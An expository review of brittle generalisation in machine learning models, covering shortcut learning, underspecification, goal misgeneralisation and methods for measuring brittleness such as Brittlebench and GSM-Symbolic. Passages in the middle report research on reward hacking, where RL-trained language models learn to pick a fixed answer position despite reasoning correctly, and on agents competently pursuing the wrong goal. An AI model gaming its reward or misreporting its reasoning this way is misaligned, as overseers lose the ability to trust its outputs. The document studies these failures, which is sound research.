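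Brittle generalisation can appear as sensitivity to surface wording, reliance on a shortcut that stops working, or competent pursuit of the wrong goal. Romanou and colleagues found sensitivity to wording even in GPT-5. These forms overlap, since a model may fail on a reworded question because it relies on a shortcut. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib (2025) found that language models, including GPT-4o, learn to associate certain sentence structures with certain subjects, and that this association can override what a prompt means.

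### Shortcut learning

The main ideas about shortcuts in neural networks date from 2019 and 2020. Researchers still use these concepts, but the experiments from that time are outdated because they used image classifiers and small language models that newer systems have long surpassed.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under different conditions. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller, so a rule based on shape, location or the number of white pixels would fit these pictures. A test set with the same layout cannot show which rule the network has learned. When the researchers moved the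 shapes, the network's accuracy fell to chance, so it had learned location.

The network applied its rule to pictures it had never seen, so it did generalise, but not in the way its developers intended. Its design contributed to this, because a convolutional network, which processes every part of a picture in the same way, could not have learned this shortcut.

Geirhos and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which a classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its prediction. More data from the same hospitals would not have helped, because the shortcut would have worked on those scans too.

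"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" recommends testing models on data with a clear distribution shift and a well-defined intended solution, and choosing tests on which most current models struggle. The last recommendation helps researchers find faults, but tests chosen because models fail them cannot show how common brittleness is.

### Underspecification

The same training procedure can produce two models that have the same test score but have learned different rules. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Which model it returns may depend on the random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and the order of the examples.

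A simple model of an epidemic illustrates the idea. Each infected person infects β others per day at first and stays infectious for D days. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, and only this rate can be estimated from early case counts. The rate is 0.2 both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. The two versions therefore fit the early data equally well, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first, compared with about 4.5% in the second.

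D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with structural failure, where the shortcut does improve the test score. For example, doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious skin lesions, which gave the model information that was not in the photographs themselves. Any model trained to predict the diagnosis as accurately as possible would use the marks. Retraining with different seeds helps separate the two causes. If all the models fail in the same way, the cause may be structural, but if they differ widely, the training procedure is underspecified.

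D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, with different seeds. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. It averaged 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about 20 times as large. Pixelation makes pictures harder to recognise, so the lower average is weak evidence of brittleness. The larger spread is better evidence, since every copy was tested on the same pictures.

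### One hundred copies of BERT

The clearest example comes from McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the final layer. On new pairs from MNLI, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and on average, two copies agreed on 93% of the labels.

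McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a set of sentence pairs built to defeat likely shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. By this rule, "The doctor visited the lawyer" would wrongly imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. The table shows accuracy on pairs where the rule gives the wrong answer, and where guessing would score 50%.

| Type of sentence | Lowest of 100 | Mean | Highest of 100 |
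|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| With a prepositional phrase ("the judge behind the manager") | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| With a relative clause ("the banker who the tourists saw") | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| With a conjunction ("the presidents and the tourists") | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive ("the senators were helped by the managers") | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The copies scored 93% to 98% on pairs where the same rule gives the right answer, so most copies were answering "implied" whenever the words matched, rather than guessing.

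These results meet the working definition. The copies did well on new pairs from the familiar source, the HANS sentences are short and people find them simple, and accuracy fell far below chance. Underspecification explains why some copies relied on the shortcut much less than others on swapped sentences, but not why every copy failed on passives. HANS shows only that the shortcut exists, because its sentences come from templates and may be rare in ordinary text.

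McCoy and colleagues suspect that many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, so which one a copy reaches depends on chance. Later work by Juneja and colleagues supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), they found that the copies that relied on word overlap and those that used grammar lie in separate basins, which are regions of low training loss with higher loss between them.

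### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A model may also keep its skills after a shift but use them towards the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. They trained an agent, a program that chooses the character's moves, and rewarded it only for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they placed it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

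In goal misgeneralisation, an agent still acts capably in a new setting but earns little reward because it appears to optimise a different reward. The reward in CoinRun was correct, so the failure there differs from one caused by a badly chosen reward, where an agent scores highly while doing something undesirable.

To make "capably" precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path. Either the agent is optimising some reward, or it is following an arbitrary fixed policy. A failure is goal misgeneralisation if the first explanation makes the path more probable. In a simple grid, the method gave a probability of over 99.9% that an agent heading for the wrong square was goal-directed, and 7% for one that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in more complex settings, so researchers have to judge from behaviour there. For example, when Langosco and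 colleagues made the end wall of CoinRun permeable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, so it had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall.

How often the agent collects the coin can be misleading, because the coin may lie in its path. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected 59.1% of randomly placed coins, only slightly more than the 55.5% collected by a baseline agent. Small changes to the training levels help. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere.

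Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, produced a similar failure in language models. They used reinforcement learning on multiple-choice maths questions where the correct answer was always option A, then tested the models with the options shuffled. Llama 3.1 8B chose A 94% of the time and got 31% of the questions right. Without the bias in training, it chose A 26% of the time and got 82% right. The larger Qwen2.5 models were mostly unaffected, so size may help within a model family, but Llama failed despite having 8 billion parameters.

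Many of the models could still do the maths. According to a language model judge, Qwen2.5 3B reached the correct answer in its reasoning but chose a wrong option on 66% of the questions. A stricter check of only the last number in the reasoning gave 19%. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but both figures were close to zero or much lower without the biased training. Some of the bias carried over to other subjects and survived retraining. After 200 more steps with shuffled options, two of the three Qwen2.5 1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of 50 MMLU questions.

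In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of identical questions, so that the two sets did not differ in difficulty. They first fine-tuned a small model to imitate two characters. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while "Bob" does the reverse. The model then scored 40% under either label. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled A raised accuracy under that label to 63% and cut accuracy under label B to zero, because the model now almost always answered as Alice. The training reward depended only on behaviour under label A, so it could not discourage refusals under label B. The researchers deliberately built in this failure, so the experiment proves that such failures are possible but not that they are common.

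### When a stronger shortcut helps

Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found a case where the more reliably a shortcut worked in training, the less likely a model was to depend on it. A simple account of shortcuts predicts the opposite, and the usual remedy is to balance the data until the shortcut is no better than chance.

The models read five whole numbers from 0 to 19 and classified their sum as odd or even. The shortcut was to check only whether the largest number was odd or even. For 3, 8, 12, 5 and 7, the sum is 35 and the largest number is 12, so the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The spurious ratio is the share of training examples where the shortcut gives the right answer. At a ratio of 0.50, the shortcut is no better than guessing.

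Chou and Hoang trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, 30 times at each setting. They counted a run as successful if the model got all 2,048 test examples right in at least one check. The shortcut gave the wrong answer on every test example. The two models below differ in their number of layers and of attention heads, the parts that select which inputs to combine.

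| Spurious ratio | One layer, one head | Two layers, two heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 33% | 0% |
| 0.70 | 7% | 43% |
| 0.90 | 0% | 77% |

The smaller model behaved as the simple account predicts, but the larger one learned the true rule more often as the shortcut became more reliable.

Chou and Hoang propose that the shortcut must first become saturated. Once a model has learned it, the examples that fit produce little error, and the exceptions produce most of the remaining learning signal. A model that relies only on a 90% shortcut does best by giving its answer a probability of 90%. Its error is then 0.1 on an example that fits and 0.9 on an exception, so each exception pulls on the weights nine times as hard. But exceptions are nine times as rare, so the total pull from each group is the same. This may be why the smaller model stayed on the shortcut, since each exception pulled 8.8 times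 as hard as an example that fit. In the larger model this ratio averaged 16.8, and Chou and Hoang suggest that its second layer had room to learn the true rule. They did not test this by intervening in training, and the higher ratio may partly result from learning the rule.

The finding has several limits:

- At a ratio of 0.50 the shortcut carries no information, so the larger model's failures there cannot come from relying on it. An imperfect shortcut may simply give the model a starting point on a task it otherwise fails to learn.
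- Success was often temporary. With stronger weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, 21 of 30 runs at 0.90 reached a perfect score, but 15 of them lost it again.
- With numbers from 0 to 10, the larger model succeeded in all ten runs at every ratio.
- In one task based on remainders after division by three, a single-layer model did better than any two-layer model.

The ratio itself had a more general effect. In another remainder task, where the shortcut used the first number, the larger model succeeded in 93% of runs at a ratio of 0.15, 90% at 0.50, and none at 0.33, which is chance level. The shortcut helped about as much when it was right less often than chance as when it was right more often.

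Chou and Hoang's results show that learning a shortcut early in training can be a step towards the true rule, and that balancing the data can remove that step. Shortcuts may still be harmful, since the smaller model became trapped and almost a quarter of the larger model's runs failed even at 0.90. The results are compatible with CoinRun, where the coin's position was a perfect guide in training and a few exceptions made a large difference, because even at 0.90 a tenth of the parity examples were exceptions. The strength of a correlation in the training data is therefore not enough to predict whether a model will be brittle.

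## Measuring brittleness

Researchers usually test a model for brittleness by altering the questions in an existing benchmark in a controlled way and comparing the model's answers before and after. Each kind of alteration is called a perturbation.

### Drops, flips and rankings

Suppose a model answers 100 questions in their original form and in three altered versions.

| Version | Right answers | Changed from right to wrong | Changed from wrong to right |
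|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | | |
| Typos | 74 | 9 | 3 |
| Extra line breaks | 80 | 7 | 7 |
| Paraphrase | 77 | 5 | 2 |

The average drop is the original score minus the mean of the altered scores, here 80 − 77 = 3 points. The worst-case drop is the original score minus the lowest altered score, here 80 − 74 = 6 points. The flip rate is the share of questions whose result changed in either direction. It is highest for the line breaks, at 14%, although they left the score unchanged at 80.

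In *perturber*, a paper on an IBM tool for altering test questions, Tran (2026) reports that swapping easily confused words barely changed any model's overall score on a science exam but flipped about fifty of each model's answers.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama 2 70B, an older chat model from Meta. But such gaps grow with the number of wordings a researcher tries, especially if the researcher picks the worst wording separately for each question. If a model had a 90% chance of answering correctly each time, whatever the wording, then with ten wordings it would get all ten right on only 35% of questions and at least one right on practically all of them. This gap of 65 points would come entirely from chance.

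A perturbation can also change how models rank against each other. Researchers report either how often the ranking changes or the rank correlation between the rankings before and after the perturbation, which is 1 if they are identical. Among six models, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation only to 0.94, but the first measure counts it the same as a complete reversal.

### Effective robustness

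A stronger model usually loses fewer points under a distribution shift simply because it makes fewer mistakes of every kind. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) introduced effective robustness to separate the two effects:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy expected from the model's ordinary score

The expected accuracy comes from a curve fitted to many standard models. ImageNetV2 is a set of photographs collected to match the original ImageNet test. People do equally well on both, but most ImageNet classifiers score about 12 points lower on ImageNetV2, according to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022). For example, a standard model with 75% on ImageNet would get about 63% on ImageNetV2, so a model with the same ImageNet score that gets 68% on ImageNetV2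 has an effective robustness of about 5 points.

Replacing each accuracy p with its logit, ln[p/(1 − p)], makes the curve roughly straight. If the line has a slope of 1 and passes through the 75% model, it gives the following expectations.

| Ordinary accuracy | Expected accuracy under shift | Expected drop |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 46.0% | 14.0 |
| 75% | 63.0% | 12.0 |
| 85% | 76.3% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 91.5% | 3.5 |

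All four models have an effective robustness of zero, although the weakest model's drop is four times the strongest's. More training data of the same kind moves a model along the line but not above it.

High effective robustness is not always useful. Suppose a new training method lowers a model's ordinary accuracy from 75% to 60% and its shifted accuracy from 63% to 55%. The model's effective robustness is now 9 points, but it does worse on both tests. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* therefore also reports relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a method produces, which here is −8 points.

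The measure is harder to apply to language models because it needs a test that represents the familiar distribution. Developers of language models rarely disclose their training data, so it is often unclear which ordinary test to use. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) addresses the choice of test for image classifiers trained on different collections of photographs, where a single ordinary test may suit one model better than another.

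### Brittlebench

Romanou and colleagues built Brittlebench, which applies 15 perturbations to existing benchmarks. They fall into four groups:

- *Word-level changes:* typos, missing function words such as "of", split or merged words, and two kinds of extra spacing.
- *Padding:* five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- *Augmentation:* a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase added to the question.
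- *Paraphrasing:* three kinds of rewording, all written by GPT-4o.

Some of these are severe. By default, each word has a 50% chance of receiving typos, far more than in most real messages.

GPT-5 checked 2,400 questions altered with the four riskiest changes (typos, missing function words, splits and merges) and classified all but five (99.8%) as still answerable. In some of those five, the change had damaged a phrase such as "greater than". Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and their labels matched GPT-5's 94% of the time.

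#### Splitting the variance

A model's results can vary because some questions are harder than others or because the same question gets different results in different wordings. Brittlebench separates the two. Score each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Then

total variance = variance of the questions' average scores + average variance within a question

The first term is the item part and the second is the prompt part. The brittleness score is the prompt part divided by the total. The smallest useful case has two questions, each in two wordings.

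| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Average | Variance within the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | Right (1) | Right (1) | 1 | 0 |
| Question 2 | Right (1) | Wrong (0) | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Three of the four answers are right, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The two item averages each lie 0.25 from their mean, so the item part is 0.25² = 0.0625. The prompt part is the mean of the variances within each item, 0 and 0.25, which is 0.125. The brittleness score is 0.125 / 0.1875 = 2/3.

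To score a whole model, Romanou and colleagues add up the variance due to prompt wording across all benchmarks and divide it by the sum of the total variances. The score was about one half for most of the open-weight models they tested and above a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. At 80% accuracy, a score of one half means that two randomly chosen wordings give different results on about 16% of questions.

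A model can have a high brittleness score and still make few errors. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in ten wordings each and gets one of the 1,000 answers wrong. Its score is 0.90, because nearly all of its small variance lies within one question. A second model is always right on 50 questions, always wrong on 30, and right in half of the wordings on the other 20. Its score is only 0.21, although wording affects its answers far more often. Reports should therefore include accuracy and the flip rate alongside the score.

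Sampling noise also raises the score. If a model has a 90% chance of getting any question right, whatever the wording, then wording has no effect. Yet as the number of wordings grows, the expected item part shrinks towards zero and the score approaches 1. Romanou and colleagues ran each wording only once, so they could not separate noise from the effect of wording, and they describe their prompt part as an upper bound. Running each wording several times would show how much of the prompt part is noise.

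#### Results by model

The main tests used six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The table gives the original accuracy and how many percentage points it fell under the most harmful perturbation in each group. The prompts contained no worked examples.

| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
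| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level changes lowered every model's scores, and larger size helped little. Paraphrases generally did little harm, perhaps because GPT-4o's rewordings made some questions clearer, but they did hurt GPT-5. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its row does not show its best performance. Its word-level drop is also uncertain, since resampling the six benchmarks gives a 95% interval of 4 to 17 points, which overlaps with the interval for Claude Opus 4.5.

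Some of the largest drops may reflect unreadable answers rather than wrong ones, because the software accepted only answers inside a specified marker. Quotation marks around the prompt cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy to 21.9%, and to 10.7% when the prompt also contained worked examples. Random guessing would score well above 10.7% on most of these questions, so the model had probably stopped following the format, which is a different fault from misunderstanding the question.

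On the programming test HumanEval, word-level changes in the prompts cut Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%, because the model copied the damaged words into its code. A program containing "numbe r" cannot run, even if its logic is correct.

A single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This figure counts any change in the order of the six, although Tran describes it as the chance that two models swap places. In three of the five neighbouring pairs, the models were within about 3 points of each other on average, so small effects were enough to reorder them. Rank correlations ranged from 0.63 for added line breaks to 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, so the more harmful perturbations did more than swap close neighbours.

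#### The effect of written reasoning

Romanou and colleagues also tested whether Claude Opus 4.5 is less brittle when it writes out its reasoning. They tested it on text with typos, missing function words and extra spaces.

| | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 |
| With reasoning | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 |

The reduction of 0.41 points is statistically significant but small, and higher accuracy alone could explain most of it. On a line of slope 1 through the logits of the first row, a model that scores 93.02% on the original questions would score 90.55% on the perturbed ones. Claude scored 90.64%, so reasoning added only about 0.1 points of effective robustness. According to a GPT-5 judge, the perturbations also lowered the quality of the reasoning.

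The accuracies here are much higher than in the main table because this analysis pooled all questions instead of averaging across benchmarks and left out questions where the software could not extract an answer.

#### Newer models

Tests of models released since then are fewer and smaller. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes GPT-5.4, with and without reasoning, but uses only 100 questions per dataset. At 90% accuracy, the margin of error on 100 questions is about 6 points, so the test could easily miss a drop of 2 or 3 points. It can detect larger drops. With step-by-step reasoning, the older GPT-4o scored 90% on GSM8K's school maths problems but only 70% when some words had swapped letters.

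*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) found that stronger models coped well with surface changes that preserved meaning. The kinds of change that caused failures also differed between models. GPT-4o mini did badly on changes to the context that Gemini 2.5 Flash handled without trouble. An average over all perturbations would hide such differences.

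### Changing a problem's numbers

Another kind of test changes the numbers in a maths problem and recalculates the correct answer. A model that has learned the method should do about as well as before, while one that has memorised the problem may fail.

The best-known example is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions, and they took this as evidence that language models do not really reason. The models are now old, and the statistical evidence was weaker than it looked.

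Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the 50 new scores with the original score as if the original were exact, but it rests on only 100 questions. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 post on the ICLR Blogposts site, Ivanova and colleagues calculated the uncertainty. Llama 3 8B got 74% on the original problems, which is compatible with a true accuracy from about 65% to 82%. Its scores on the new sets, from about 69% to 81%, all lie within that range.

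The new problems could also be harder. In one published template, the total number of toys was 62 in the original problem but between 100 and 500 in the new versions. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that the larger numbers alone would lower the accuracy of Microsoft's small model Phi-3.5 mini by 4.5 points on this template. Its measured drop over all templates was 5.9 points. For Llama 3 8B, the estimate was 0.8 points.

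Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open-weight models, with a statistical model that allows some templates to be harder than others. Only 8 showed a significant change. The new problems contained larger numbers overall, and when the analysis accounted for this, 4 of the 8 changes were no longer significant. Asking the models for Python code instead of worked arithmetic removed the effect in phi-2, which suggests that its errors came from calculation.

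One hundred templates are too few to detect small drops reliably, so a non-significant result does not prove that a model is robust. The reanalysis undermines the general claim about reasoning, but it does not establish how many of the other 12 models had a modest weakness.

#### Irrelevant clauses

*GSM-Symbolic* reported that adding one irrelevant clause to a problem cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this test with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple had not released the original clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones. The accuracy drops were similar to those in *GSM-Symbolic*.

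However, many of the clauses could be read as relevant. For example, a problem about prices might mention that the items "were on sale for €12 each" last month, which leaves some doubt about which price to use. GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the 945 clauses as truly irrelevant. Accuracy on those fell by at most 2 points, and no drop was distinguishable from zero.

This shows how much an ambiguous perturbation can exaggerate brittleness, but the filter may understate it. A language model chose which clauses to keep, and it may have rejected the ones that confuse language models. Claude, acting as a second judge, kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. Only human judgements would provide an independent check.

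#### Automatic numeric remapping

Writing templates by hand takes time. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, automated the process and kept the numbers small. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the question asks for the total. The method has four steps:

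1. A language model writes the solution as a formula, 48 + 48/2, and a program confirms that it gives the known answer of 72.
2. The language model proposes new values that suit the story, such as 30 friends and "a fifth as many".
3. The program calculates the new answer, 30 + 30/5 = 36.
4. The language model lists the phrases that must change, and the program replaces them and checks the result.

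Barker and colleagues started from problems that GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had answered correctly. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent. MAWPS and MultiArith are collections of shorter, more regular problems.

| Model | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, new numbers | MAWPS, new numbers | MultiArith, new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 94.3 | 87.8 | 98.8 | 100.0 |
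| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 83.0 | 80.6 | 96.6 | 98.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.4 | 74.2 | 98.3 | 98.4 |

Barker and colleagues report GSM8K drops of 12 points for GPT-OSS, 19 for DeepSeek-R1 and 26 for Gemma 4, all measured from a baseline of 100%. That baseline is correct only for GPT-OSS, because the other two models had not solved all the selected problems in their original form. The models' original scores show that DeepSeek-R1 had solved between 82% and 88% of the problems GPT-OSS got right, and Gemma 4 between 80% and 86%. If the problems in the final test are typical of those problems, the real drops are about 1 to 7 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 6 to 12 for Gemma 4.

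The 12 points for GPT-OSS may also be too high. The problems a model got right once include some it answered by luck, and it might have missed a few of them on a second attempt. Asking the original questions again would have shown how many. Faulty rewriting may also have contributed, since only 39% of the GSM8K problems passed the automatic checks and people did not review all of the rest. The near-perfect results on the simpler collections show that new numbers alone need not cause errors.

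### Bounding the worst case

All these methods require the correct answers to the altered questions, but an evaluator often has only the inputs from the new setting. The standard approach then is to give more weight to familiar examples that resemble the new inputs, and to combine this with a prediction of the model's error on each input. This can correct only for differences that the evaluator's representation of the text captures. It misses others that may matter, such as who wrote the text or details that the representation loses.

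In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin and colleagues calculate how much worse the model could do because of these hidden differences:

worst-case error = adjusted estimate + ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

Two of the five factors come from the data. σ is the typical size of the mistakes in predicting the model's error, and ν grows as the weights become more uneven. The other three depend on the hidden variables. C_Y measures how much these variables would improve predictions of the model's error, C_D measures how much they would change the weights, and ρ measures how closely those two effects are correlated.

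For example, suppose the adjusted estimate is an error rate of 20%, with σ = 0.35 and ν = 1.2. The worst case is 24.2% if the product of the three unknown factors is 0.1, and 32.6% if it is 0.3. The evaluator has to choose this product, for instance by leaving out a known variable and measuring how much the estimate changes.

Lin and colleagues tested the approach with GPT-4.1, using competition maths problems as the familiar data and two altered versions as the new data. One version changes surface features such as the numbers, and the other changes the logic of the solution. The standard adjustment overestimated performance on both, but more so when the logic changed. The worst-case estimate reached the true performance once the hidden variables were assumed to be strong enough.

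However, finding that strength required the correct answers. Without them, the bound is only as reliable as the evaluator's assumption, and a value from one dataset may not suit another. When Lin and colleagues used the bound to train models, the best value of the product was about 0.8 for an emotion dataset and 0.06 for a hate speech dataset. The bound also covers shifts that make the task harder, so a poor worst case is not in itself evidence of brittleness.

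### Choosing a set of perturbations

The right set of input changes depends on the claim being tested. To estimate how a chatbot will cope with its users, an evaluator should use the mistakes and phrasings that appear in real messages, about as often as they appear there. Rare or extreme changes are reasonable when searching for hidden faults, but the resulting drops in score do not predict everyday performance. To test for memorised answers, changing the numbers in a question is more useful than adding typos.

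Some popular perturbations change the task. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) sometimes replaces the correct option in a multiple-choice question with "None of these". The model must then rule out every other option instead of recognising the right one, which may be harder for people as well. A lower score on such questions meets the working definition of brittleness only if people or other models find them as easy as the originals.

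Studies define "meaning-preserving" differently. Tran's catalogue contains 68 perturbations in 11 families. A language model judged that formatting changes and padding always kept the meaning in Tran's sample, but that word-level changes did so only 74% of the time. Romanou and colleagues report 99.8% for similar changes, but they use a more lenient criterion, which is whether the altered text still leads to the same answer. Evaluators should publish their criterion and have people check a sample. They should also ask the unaltered questions several times to see how many answers change even when the wording stays the same.

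Changing only the perturbation set can produce very different scores. *GSM-SEM* (2026) generates new versions of GSM8K problems. The score of xAI's Grok 3 dropped by 1.1% with no filter on the versions and by 14.0% with the strictest filter, while GPT-4.1's dropped by 2.8% and 12.2%. Typo tests also differ in how many words they alter. Kodavali and Singh alter 10%, 30% or 50% of the words, while Brittlebench by default gives each word a 50% chance of being altered.

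Studies also differ in their benchmarks, their treatment of unreadable answers and whether they report the average or the worst drop. Results can change between versions of the same paper. Tran quotes a maximum drop of 12% from Brittlebench, but the October 2026 revision of Brittlebench gives about 21%. Tran's tool reduces one source of variation by applying a rule-based perturbation identically every time the settings are the same. Two studies that use it could still get different scores for the same model if their questions or marking methods differ.

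## Compression, diversity and generalisation

"Compression" has two meanings in machine learning. Data compression encodes a text in fewer bits by predicting it well, and it can test generalisation without questions or marked answers. Model compression makes a trained model smaller, which can affect the variety of its outputs and its performance on unfamiliar inputs.

### Predictions as codes

A compression program gives short codes to likely outputs and long codes to unlikely ones. Suppose people's answers to "Name a tree" are evenly split among four trees, but a model favours oak. A code based on the model's probabilities would give oak a shorter code than the other three trees.

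| Answer | Real share | Model's probability | Code | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Maple | 1/4 | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
| Pine | 1/4 | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
| Birch | 1/4 | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |

Each code's length is the surprisal of the answer under the model. The average length over the real answers is (1 + 2 + 3 + 3) / 4 = 2.25 bits, which is the cross-entropy. The best code for these answers would use 2 bits for each, so the model's code uses 0.25 bits more than necessary per answer on average, which is the forward KL divergence. If the model's probability for birch fell to one in a thousand, each birch would need about 10 bits, so missing a mode increases the average code length.

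Real probabilities are rarely powers of one half, so programs use arithmetic coding. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and narrows it at every token, in proportion to the token's probability. In the example, "oak" narrows the interval to a width of 1/2, and "pine" then narrows it to 1/16. Any number inside the final interval identifies the text, and specifying one takes about as many bits as the text's total surprisal, which is 4 bits here. The decoder needs the same model to retrace the intervals.

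### Why the text must be new

A model can compress its training data by memorising it. A model that stores 1,000 training texts and gives each a probability of 1 in 1,000 can encode any of them in 10 bits, however long the text is. But it gives every other text a probability of zero, so it cannot encode any new text at all. A model can compress new text only if it has learned regularities that the new text shares with the training data.

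No model can average fewer bits on new text than the text's own entropy. A model that averages fewer on its training data has learned which words happened to occur there. In *Know Your Limits*, Badger and Neligeorge (2025) estimate the entropy of each token with a separate model that sees a summary of the whole text, then train ordinary language models to approach that value without going below it. They prove that this improves generalisation in a restricted sense, and generalisation also improved in their experiments with small models.

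Badger and Neligeorge report compression in bits per byte because different models split text into different tokens. For example, a loss of 2.6 nats per token is 3.75 bits per token, or 0.96 bits per byte if tokens average 3.92 bytes. On a varied collection of texts, large models such as Llama 3.1 405B reach about 0.54 bits per byte.

### Compressing text from after the training cutoff

The surest way to find text that a model has not seen is to use text from after its training ended. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested 14 base models, now long out of date, on text from every month between January 2017 and November 2023, treating 2023 as the unseen period. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, first for 2017–2022 and then for 2023. The last row is gzip, an ordinary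 compression program with no training data.

| | Wikipedia | BBC news | Code | Scientific papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.53 → 7.64 | 7.43 → 7.83 | 3.95 → 4.04 | 8.46 → 8.37 |
| LLaMA 7B | 7.42 → 7.75 | 8.13 → 8.53 | 4.16 → 4.45 | 9.28 → 9.19 |
| LLaMA 65B | 3.57 → 4.67 | 7.24 → 7.99 | 3.30 → 3.76 | 8.39 → 8.38 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 9.40 → 9.37 | 9.34 → 9.57 | 2.99 → 3.48 | 10.07 → 9.89 |
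| gzip | 37.78 → 37.66 | 36.49 → 37.29 | 17.94 → 16.21 | 33.07 → 33.00 |

Gzip provides an independent check on how hard the text is to compress. It compressed the 2023 code better than the earlier code, so more irregular text does not explain why the language models did worse on the 2023 code. Gzip also did worse on the 2023 news, which may explain part of the models' decline on news. The models did slightly better on scientific papers from 2023 than on earlier ones, perhaps because academic style changes little.

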